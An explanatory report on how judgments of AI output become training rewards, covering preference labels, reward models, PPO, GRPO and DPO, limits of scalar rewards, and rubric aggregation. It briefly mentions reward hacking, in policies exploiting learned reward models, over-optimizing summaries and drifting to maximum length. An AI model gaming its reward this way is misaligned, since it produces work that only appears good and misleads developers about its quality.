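# What training feedback should record besides a single reward number

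## How judgments of AI output become training rewards

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. That text contains both good and bad answers, and a model that imitates all of it will produce both. Developers therefore add a further stage, called post-training, in which people, programs or other models judge the model's outputs. These judgments are the training feedback, and a training algorithm uses them to make the kinds of output that were rated highly more likely.

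Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The *evaluator* is the person or system that judges the outputs. Most training methods need very little information from the evaluator. Some take a *scalar reward*, a single number for how good the output was. Others take a *preference label*, which records only which of two outputs was better. The *feedback record* is everything the developer stores about one judgment, and the reward may be only one field in it.

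### Where the method came from

Most of this relies on reinforcement learning, which lets a program try things and shifts it towards whatever earns more reward. Its early successes came in settings with a ready-made score, such as video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) took on tasks for which nobody could write down a score. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari player and asked which was better. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and a second learned to act in ways that the first would score highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

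The database behind this already left out information. It stored each pair of clips with a score of 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each if they tied. When a contractor could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

OpenAI then applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a dataset of more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries. OpenAI's shorter account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained with human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human-written summaries. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the longest length allowed.

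*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this method from summaries to a wide range of instructions. Labelers preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a comparison to a score

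Suppose the prompt is "Why do the seasons change?" The policy writes two answers. Answer A explains that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for part of the year. Answer B makes the common mistake of saying that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. The evaluator reads both and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, the two answers and the label "A preferred".

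Both the guidance evaluators receive and the interface they use shape that choice. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) lists written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations with the researchers as influences on labelers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at once, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. With other interfaces, evaluators rate how much better one answer is than another. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which the developers still reduced to a two-way label for training. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone does the same, giving the training method the labels "chosen" and "rejected" but not any ratings.

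People cannot read every output the policy produces in training, so the developer trains a *reward model*, which learns from past judgments to score new outputs in the evaluators' place. It is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number.

The evaluator never supplied a number, only a choice, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

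P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1+exp(-1)), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that an evaluator will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

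Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the evaluator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if the evaluator picked B. In the second case, the algorithm adjusts the reward model more strongly, lowering A's score relative to B's. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores come to fit the choices as well as they can.

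The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1, so a reward model's score is meaningful only when compared with its scores for other answers to the same prompt.

### From a score to a changed policy

At this stage, the developer doesn't need the human evaluator. In the InstructGPT work, this stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm slightly raises or lowers the policy's probability of giving that answer.

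As a standard safeguard, the algorithm maximizes the reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, multiplied by a constant, β. Without it, the policy can start producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are unreliable. OpenAI tested this in the summarization project by training policies to optimize the reward model's score more and more strongly. Past a certain point, labelers found that the summaries got worse.

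For both the summaries and InstructGPT, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It needs yet another network, often as large as the policy itself, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group serves as its own yardstick. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

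advantage = (its reward - the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two answers get an advantage of +1 and the last two get -1. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. In the basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so training also makes a wrong sentence more likely when it appears in a good answer. If all the answers earn the same reward, training has no basis for favoring any of them.

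Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The rewards for those answers have a small spread, so dividing by it makes the advantages larger.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) removes the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, reward minus a penalty for drift, which has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

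reward = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two answers to the same prompt share that last term, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. The remaining formula predicts the evaluator's choice from the policy's own probabilities, so the developer can train the policy directly on preference labels.

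In the seasons example with β at 0.1, suppose training has so far made A twice as likely as in the starting model and B half as likely. The implied rewards are then about +0.07 and -0.07, apart from the shared term, and the formula gives A a 53% chance of being preferred. Because the evaluator did prefer A, training keeps raising A's likelihood relative to B's. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards currently rank in the wrong order.

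DPO and GRPO need different records. DPO can run on a fixed file of pairs and labels and never needs a stored number. GRPO, like PPO, generates fresh outputs throughout training, and each one needs a reward immediately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats the choice between fixed data and fresh outputs as perhaps the most consequential in the design.

### Programs and models as evaluators

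Training can involve millions of outputs. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model, R1-Zero, with GRPO for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

A program judged the outputs of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. For math problems, it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a box, with the known solution. For code, it ran the model's program against a set of tests. A second reward, weighted equally, depended on whether the output followed the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

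Programs can also create preference labels. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without it, and marks the first poem as preferred without anyone having to read either.

Most requests have no such test, and models now do much of the judging for them. For the later, general-purpose R1, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on the judgments of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four results and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap.

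A newer practice gives the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the task, often with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a general form in which the judge scores each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to models that write research reports. A model judge gives the report a whole number from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The system rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, takes their weighted average, and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. GRPO then trains the model on the total. Rubrics extend training to tasks with no single right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

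Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish reward models that output only a score from "generative" ones, which first write a critique and then derive the reward from it.

Human preference data is expensive (Lambert gives about $500,000 for a small contract), and many newcomers use AI feedback instead. The exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to tell from outside how far all this has displaced people. Rewards can also influence a released model indirectly. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialist models, using reinforcement learning among other methods, and then trained a single model to match their output probabilities.

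### One judgment as a record and as a number

Suppose three evaluators judge answer A, the one about the Earth's tilt, for accuracy and completeness. Each accepts it only if it is both accurate and complete. The developer stores the share of evaluators who accept it.

| | Accurate? | Complete? | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
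| **Stored reward** | | | **1/3** |

Such disagreement is common. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Oddly, two of the three evaluators in the table call the answer accurate and two call it complete, yet only one accepts it. The discussion of criteria below returns to this puzzle.

The training algorithm receives only the 1/3. Under GRPO, the effect of that reward depends on the other answers in the group. If three other answers to the same prompt all earned 0, answer A has an advantage of about +1.73 and becomes more likely. If the other three all earned 1, its advantage is about -1.73 and it becomes less likely.

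The number 1/3 alone omits four kinds of information. It leaves out the criteria, which were accuracy and completeness, and the rule that an answer had to pass on both. It also leaves out who the evaluators were, since the same fraction could come from three science teachers, three runs of one model, or a mixture of people and programs. The evaluators' reasons are missing too, even from the table. Evaluator 3 might have answered "no" because of one careless phrase about sunlight or because the whole explanation seemed wrong. Finally, the number omits uncertainty. It would be the same if all three evaluators were sure of their answers or if evaluator 2 had hesitated and might say "yes" tomorrow.

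## What one number can carry and what it loses

The argument against keeping only the number has four premises:

1. The developer computes the reward from the evaluator's judgment.
2. Different judgments can yield the same reward.
3. Some later use of the feedback depends on the differences between those judgments.
4. Nothing that anyone computes from the reward alone can restore those differences.

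If all four premises are true, a developer who keeps only the reward loses something that a later user will want. The premise that nothing can restore the differences can be proved with simple algebra. Suppose y is a judgment and f is the rule that turns it into a reward. If f(y1) = f(y2), then g(f(y1)) = g(f(y2)) for any further calculation g, so even a better reward model or a bigger computer can't recover the difference from the reward. The other three premises need more careful argument.

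### Testing the premises

In the seasons example, three evaluators each answered yes or no on accuracy and completeness, and the developer stored 1/3, the share who accepted the answer. Each evaluator can answer in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible tables of answers. Of these, 27 give a reward of 0, 27 give 1/3, nine give 2/3 and one gives 1. Someone who later finds 1/3 in the file can't tell which of 27 tables it came from.

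*STRIDE* (2026), which proposes step-by-step language feedback for reasoning models, states the loss in terms of information theory. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question with even odds. If R is the reward and Z is the guidance that would put the reasoning right, then

I(R; Z) ≤ H(R)

Here I(R; Z) is the information the reward gives about the guidance, and H(R) is the entropy of the reward, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A pass/fail reward has at most 1 bit of entropy. If all 64 tables in the seasons example are equally likely, the full table holds 6 bits and the stored share holds about 1.5 bits.

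*STRIDE* also argues that many different judgments must share the same reward because reasoning has far more dimensions than a single number. This is less convincing, since a number with enough digits can encode all of those judgments. The developer could store 0.333111001, where the last six digits record the evaluators' yes and no answers. But that number would be an encoded feedback record, and a training algorithm would treat the extra digits as a tiny difference in quality. Rewards lose information because they are coarse and have to measure quality.

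Developers do not always compute the reward from a fuller judgment. An evaluator who gives an overall rating on gut feeling may never have considered separate criteria. In that case there is nothing more to keep, and the developer would have to ask for more, which takes time. Generative reward models, by contrast, generate written reasoning before the score. According to *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), developers typically discard this text and keep only the score. They have already paid to generate the text, so keeping it would cost little more than storage.

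Whether the differences matter later depends on the developer's plans. Suppose the developer decides next year that only accuracy should count. In the table, two of the three evaluators called the answer accurate, so the new reward is 2/3. A developer who had kept only the old reward of 1/3 couldn't tell whether the new one should be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Developers can sometimes get around the algebraic limit because they rarely have the reward alone. They usually keep the prompt and the answer, and can pay evaluators to judge them again. The new judgment may come from different people with different instructions, and it can't show why the original evaluators decided as they did. A large set of rewards can also provide information that a single reward doesn't. For example, a reward model can learn that evaluators care about accuracy from thousands of labels that don't record it, because the model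 is trained on the answers as well. The theory at the end of this section gives one way to calculate how many labels this takes.

### When the number is enough

A developer with one fixed goal, a settled aggregation rule and no plans to reuse the feedback can keep only the number and lose nothing that matters. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero on math problems came close to this, because the goal was a correct final answer, which a program could recheck at any time.

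Training on a single reward per attempt can work with very little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied about 320,000 bits. Training only the smallest possible LoRA, with about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied 5.3 million bits.

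A pass/fail verdict provides a full bit of information on average only if the policy passes half the time. If it passes once in 100 attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. For comparison, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. A verdict on a million-token attempt provides at most one bit on average for the whole attempt.

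*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) proposes that the few bits in a verdict work so well because they all concern the task, whereas most of the information in next-word prediction concerns something else. Its author calls this explanation speculative. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers tends to work less well, even though it gives the model a signal on every token.

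The explanation holds only if the starting model is already close to the desired behavior, because so few bits can't teach a language from scratch. The author also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward is perfectly specified. When it isn't, the reward trains the policy precisely towards the wrong behavior, and a developer who kept only the total scores will struggle to find out which criterion caused the problem.

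### The dispute over scalar rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued for years about whether a single number is enough, though mostly in a different sense from the one in this report. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal or purpose can be described as maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, makes the bolder claim that maximizing total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities, as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarizes it. Someone could accept that a reward can express any goal and still doubt that maximizing reward produces intelligence.

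Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a company. They accepted that agents have several objectives, but argued that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. They also preferred one general method to a separate method for each kind of goal, since a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

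Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agreed that a scalar reward could give rise to some abilities, such as imitation. But they objected that weighted combinations rule out some reasonable choices. Suppose a policy can write three answers, which an evaluator scores from 0 to 10:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 10 |
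| Answer C | 4 | 4 |

An evaluator who needs some of both would pick C, but no weighted average ranks it first. With any weights, C averages 4, and the better of A and B averages at least 5.

A single reward number can still implement a nonlinear rule about individual answers, such as rewarding each answer with the lower of its two scores. A and B then earn 0, and C earns 4. But it can fail when the rule is about averages over everything a policy does. Suppose the developer ranks policies by whichever is lower, their average accuracy or their average completeness. A policy that always writes A gets 0, and so does one that always writes B. A policy that chooses between A and B by coin toss averages 5 on both measures, so it gets 5. No reward for individual answers can reproduce this ranking, because the coin-tossing policy's expected reward is always halfway between the rewards for A and B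 and can't exceed both.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if one scalar reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several average rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that order. Except in degenerate cases, a scalar reward therefore can't reproduce the order given by a rule that ranks policies by their worst average, puts one objective strictly before another, or maximizes one objective once another has reached a threshold.

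Whether a reward can express a task depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate show that if the task is one desired policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, some reward makes that policy optimal. They use a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward must also order the imperfect ones it produces.

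Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, or over lotteries between histories, and prove that a scalar reward can express those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, one is at least as good as the other.
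- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

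The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern for rational choice under uncertainty. With the fifth, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h takes a simple form:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step. The proof is machine-checked.

The coin-tosser violates independence. A and B are equally good, so mixing each half and half with B should give equally good results. But A mixed with B gets 5, while B mixed with B is just B and gets 0.

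Limits on harm can violate independence too, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar constraint. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose rate of harmful answers is at most 1%. Policy X has a helpfulness of 10 and a harm rate of 2%, and policy Y has 6 and 1%. The developer prefers Y, because X breaks the limit. Then suppose the developer mixes each half and half with a policy that refuses everything, which scores 0 on both. The X mixture has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm rate of 1%, so it's allowed, and it beats the Y mixture's 3, which reverses the preference. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly argues that an animal having several drives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis, but that drives that work as thresholds can.

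The condition about time matters when the reward for each step ignores the steps before it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks. Suppose a policy writes two paragraphs and may use British or American spelling, but must use the same one in both. If each paragraph is rewarded separately, the two consistent versions have the same combined reward as the two mixed versions, so the consistent versions can't both score higher than both mixed ones. An evaluator who reads the whole text can reward consistency directly. Evaluators of language models usually judge the whole answer, so the conditions about lotteries matter more here than the one about time.

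People still dispute whether the conditions are reasonable. A defender can say that someone whose preferences between two options reverse when each is mixed with a third doesn't have a coherent goal, while a critic can reply that limits on harm are among the most ordinary goals people have. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Bowling and Martin's paper, which Abel also co-wrote, neither affirms nor refutes the hypothesis.

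### Expressing a goal, carrying evidence and storing a record

The dispute runs together three questions that have different answers.

Can a number express a goal? It can for goals that meet the five conditions, and the conditions show exactly where it fails.

A judgment is evidence about what the developer wants from the policy. A reward can specify that goal perfectly and still convey very little of the evidence. For example, a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else specifies the goal exactly, but a policy that receives 0 learns nothing about which line was wrong.

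The developer can store more than the training algorithm uses. GRPO requires one number for each answer, but the developer can store the whole table of judgments and calculate the reward of 1/3 from it when training needs it. If the aggregation rule changes, the developer can calculate a new reward from the same table without changing the algorithm.

Several of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments are about storing information on each objective. They point out that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. They also want people to be able to review a bad outcome and see which trade-off led to it, whereas a system with one reward can show only that its action had the highest expected reward. A developer could accept Silver and colleagues' view that reward is enough to produce intelligence and still record scores for accuracy and completeness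 separately.

The main drawback of recording more is usually the extra time it takes evaluators, who can make a bare comparison in only a few seconds. Extra fields can also be wrong, and a field helps training only if something uses it.

### A theory of learning from language feedback

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how much better evidence helps when the goal stays the same. In each round, a learner chooses an action, such as an answer to a question, and receives feedback in words. The action has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The aim is to keep *regret* low, meaning the total reward the learner misses by not choosing the best action every time.

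The learner starts with a set of *hypotheses*. Each is a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward and the feedback for every action. For a system that recommends films, a hypothesis might be that the user likes recent fantasy films. One hypothesis is true, and the learner has to act well without knowing which.

A *hypothesis verifier* takes an action a, feedback o and a hypothesis η, and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the feedback is consistent with the hypothesis. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads. If the feedback is "match", the chance of heads can't be 0, so that hypothesis gets a loss of 1. The other two remain possible and get a loss of 0. Like a software test, the verifier can rule out a hypothesis but can't prove one true. If the feedback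 added that the coin seemed to favor tails, a good verifier could rule out more.

The *transfer eluder dimension* measures how hard it is to learn from a given kind of feedback. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of actions in which, at each step, two hypotheses fit the earlier feedback about equally well but predict clearly different rewards for the next action. Informative feedback quickly eliminates such disagreements, so the dimension is small.

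In symbols, take earlier actions a1, ..., an and a tolerance ε. Let E(ai, η, η′) be the average loss of hypothesis η on the feedback to ai if η′ is true, minus the lowest average loss that any hypothesis could get there. A new action a is *ε-transfer dependent* on the earlier ones if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η′,

E(a1, η, η′) + ... + E(an, η, η′) ≤ ε² implies |r(η, a) - r(η′, a)| ≤ ε

where r(η, a) is the reward that η predicts for a. In other words, hypotheses that fit the old feedback must nearly agree about the new action. If some pair doesn't, the action is *ε-transfer independent*. The dimension, written dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε) for a set of hypotheses H, is the length of the longest series in which every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it, for some ε′ of at least ε.

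Xu and colleagues apply this to a reasoning problem with a hidden solution of L steps and N options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With N = 10 and L = 5, there are 100,000 possible solutions. Suppose the correct one is 3-7-1-4-9 and the learner tries 3-7-2-4-8. The table compares four kinds of feedback on this attempt. The last two columns give the scale of the transfer eluder dimension, leaving out constants.

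| Feedback | Content | Solutions still possible | Dimension scales as | With N = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | wrong | 99,999 | N^L | 100,000 |
| Index of the first error | step 3 | 900 | N × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first error | step 3 should be 1 | 100 | L | 5 |
| Full demonstration | 3-7-1-4-9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With pass/fail feedback, each failure rules out only the solution the learner just tried. If the feedback gives the index of the first error, the learner can solve one step at a time, trying at most ten options for each. The exact bound is 51, which includes one for the correct solution. A correction removes the search within each step, so the number of attempts depends only on the number of steps, and a demonstration provides the full solution.

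The goal and the hidden reward are the same in all four rows, and only the evidence differs. The main problem with a pass/fail verdict is that it's so predictable. A random first attempt fails 99,999 times in 100,000, so the verdict supplies about 0.0002 bits on average, while the index of the first error supplies about 0.5. The verdict's one-bit ceiling matters less, because it takes only about 17 bits to pick out one solution from 100,000.

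The gap can be even larger when feedback covers every part of an answer. Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing a hidden 20-digit string of zeros and ones. Pass/fail feedback leaves about a million strings to search, while feedback on whether each digit is right reveals the whole string after one attempt, giving a dimension of 1. They also prove that, by this measure, richer feedback is never harder to learn from than the reward, provided the verifier can use the feedback to distinguish any hypotheses that predict different rewards.

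They designed an algorithm called HELiX to show that a learner can exploit a small dimension. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic hypothesis. The bound on its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4) and to the square root of the dimension, with some smaller factors. The drop from 100,000 to 50 in the table, a factor of 2,000, therefore lowers the bound by a factor of about 45. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, an approximate version of HELiX, run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally earned more reward than the same model did when it just reasoned and chose a move. The model's weights never changed, so these results don't show how well training on such feedback would work.

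The example also exaggerates how much detailed feedback helps a capable policy, because the learner in the example starts with no idea which steps are likely. If a trained model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 33% of the time, and a pass/fail verdict carries about 0.9 bits. This fits the finding that simple rewards work well on strong starting models. Detailed feedback matters most on problems the policy almost never solves.

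The dimension also isn't a lower bound on difficulty. If the feedback identifies the best action but contains no information about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner can succeed on its second try. Xu and colleagues leave open how to find a measure that handles such cases.

All of these guarantees require a learner that can interpret the feedback. The learner needs a verifier that can tell which hypotheses the feedback contradicts, a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and a way to work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies. If the feedback is random text, or the learner can interpret it no better than random text, it rules out no hypotheses and the dimension is infinite.

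The feedback must also be *unbiased*, meaning that if η is true, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss on the feedback to any action. Occasional mistakes by the evaluator or verifier are acceptable because they average out, but systematic mistakes are not. If the average error can be as large as Δ, the regret bound gains a term of order √Δ that grows with the number of rounds, so collecting more feedback doesn't remove it.

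Suppose the evaluator in the reasoning problem always overlooks errors in step 3. For the attempt 3-7-2-4-8, it reports the first error in step 5. The learner concludes that the first four steps are right and changes only the last step until it reaches 3-7-2-4-9. The evaluator finds no errors in that solution, so the learner settles on it, although its true reward is 0. The first misleading report alone ruled out the correct solution and more than 99,900 others, whereas a mistaken "wrong" from a pass/fail evaluator would have ruled out only one solution.

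## Recording the criteria behind a judgment

The seasons example used two *criteria*, accuracy and completeness. A criterion is a stated quality that someone judges an output on. In a rubric, each criterion can have a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts. The *aggregation rule* combines the separate results into one. In the example, each evaluator accepted the answer only if it passed on both criteria, and the developer used the share of evaluators who accepted it, 1/3, as the reward.

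In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) ask that a rubric state its criteria in words, organize them, keep them independent and make each one checkable on its own. They call a rubric *analytic* if it scores each dimension of quality separately, such as clarity from 1 to 5. They call it *atomic* if every criterion is a minimal yes/no question, such as whether the answer mentions the tilt of the Earth's axis. Evaluators can disagree about what a 3 out of 5 means, so yes/no questions are easier to apply consistently, but they don't record degrees of quality.

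A developer can set the criteria before anyone judges or infer them afterwards. Among methods that set them beforehand, Shan and Shao describe some that apply the same principles to every prompt, some that use a new rubric for each prompt, and some that revise the criteria during training as the policy changes. With all of these methods, the record shows what the evaluator was supposed to look for. A criterion that someone infers later, from a comment or from the verdict itself, is only a hypothesis about the judgment, because it can fit the verdict perfectly without having influenced it.

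### Opposite faults with the same total

The most common aggregation rule for rubrics is the weighted sum described earlier. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide it by the total weight, so that rewards are comparable between prompts with different rubrics:

reward = (w1 × c1 + ... + wk × ck) / (w1 + ... + wk)

Here cj is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wj is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues give a weight of 1.0 to criteria labeled "essential", 0.7 to "important" ones and 0.3 to "optional" ones. They give 0.9 to "pitfall" criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a common mistake.

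With these weights, a rubric for "Why do the seasons change?" might have a short answer, "The Earth's axis is tilted," and a longer one, "In summer your half of the Earth gets more direct sunlight, while the other half has winter."

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the Earth's axis is tilted | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains that summer sunlight is more direct | 0.7 | no | yes |
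| Mentions that the hemispheres have opposite seasons | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Doesn't blame the distance to the sun | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **1.9/2.9 = 0.66** | **1.9/2.9 = 0.66** |

The short answer gives the cause but leaves out the mechanism, while the longer answer does the reverse. GRPO treats them as equally good, although correcting the two faults requires different training examples.

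The table also shows that an important point and an optional one together make up for a missing essential one, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so "essential" doesn't mean required here. To require the tilt, the developer would need a different rule, such as a reward of 0 for any answer that omits it.

The same problem arises with numbers that don't come from a rubric. In the Meta paper *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent create benchmarks that other models would find difficult. Low scores could mean that a benchmark was difficult, but they could also result from a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty grader. The researchers therefore had a model review each benchmark for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness, and give an overall verdict. In one case, the review traced suspiciously high scores to notes in the evidence files that gave away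 the answers.

### How consistent evaluators produce an inconsistent majority

The original table of three evaluators contained a puzzle, which is easier to see with a row for the majority:

| | Accurate? | Complete? | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Every evaluator follows the rule for accepting an answer, but the majority row breaks it.

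The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One majority of judges can find that the contract was valid and a different majority that the defendant broke it, while most judges still rule for the defendant. Philosophers call the general version the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can avoid it while meeting a few modest conditions: handling any combination of individually consistent judgments, counting all evaluators equally, deciding every question by the same method, and always returning complete and consistent answers.

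In practice, developers don't decide every question by the same method. They can take a majority vote on each criterion and apply the rule to the results, which leads them to accept the answer. Or they can have each evaluator apply the rule and then take a vote on the verdicts, which leads them to reject it. Voting on the criteria makes the group's decision follow from its stated reasons, while voting on the verdicts avoids accepting an answer that two of the three evaluators would reject.

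A weighted sum avoids the conflict if the developer averages at every step instead of taking a majority vote. With equal weights, the three evaluators give scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 2/3, and averaging each criterion first gives the same result. But a weighted sum lets strengths make up for faults, so an answer that is complete but false earns half the reward. A developer who wants strict requirements still faces the dilemma.

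A developer who stores only the reward, or only the totals for each criterion, can't tell whether the conflict occurred. Of the 27 possible tables that give a reward of 1/3, only six contain the conflict. If the totals are two judgments of "accurate" and two of "complete", nine tables are possible, and six of them contain it.

Storing both summaries would reveal a problem but not its cause. Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 had both found the answer accurate and complete, but evaluator 2 had rejected it for its condescending tone, and evaluator 3 had found it neither accurate nor complete. The totals would be the same, but the developer should then add a criterion for tone, whereas in the original case the problem is the aggregation rule. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of each evaluator's result on each criterion.

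### Choosing a criterion and judging by it

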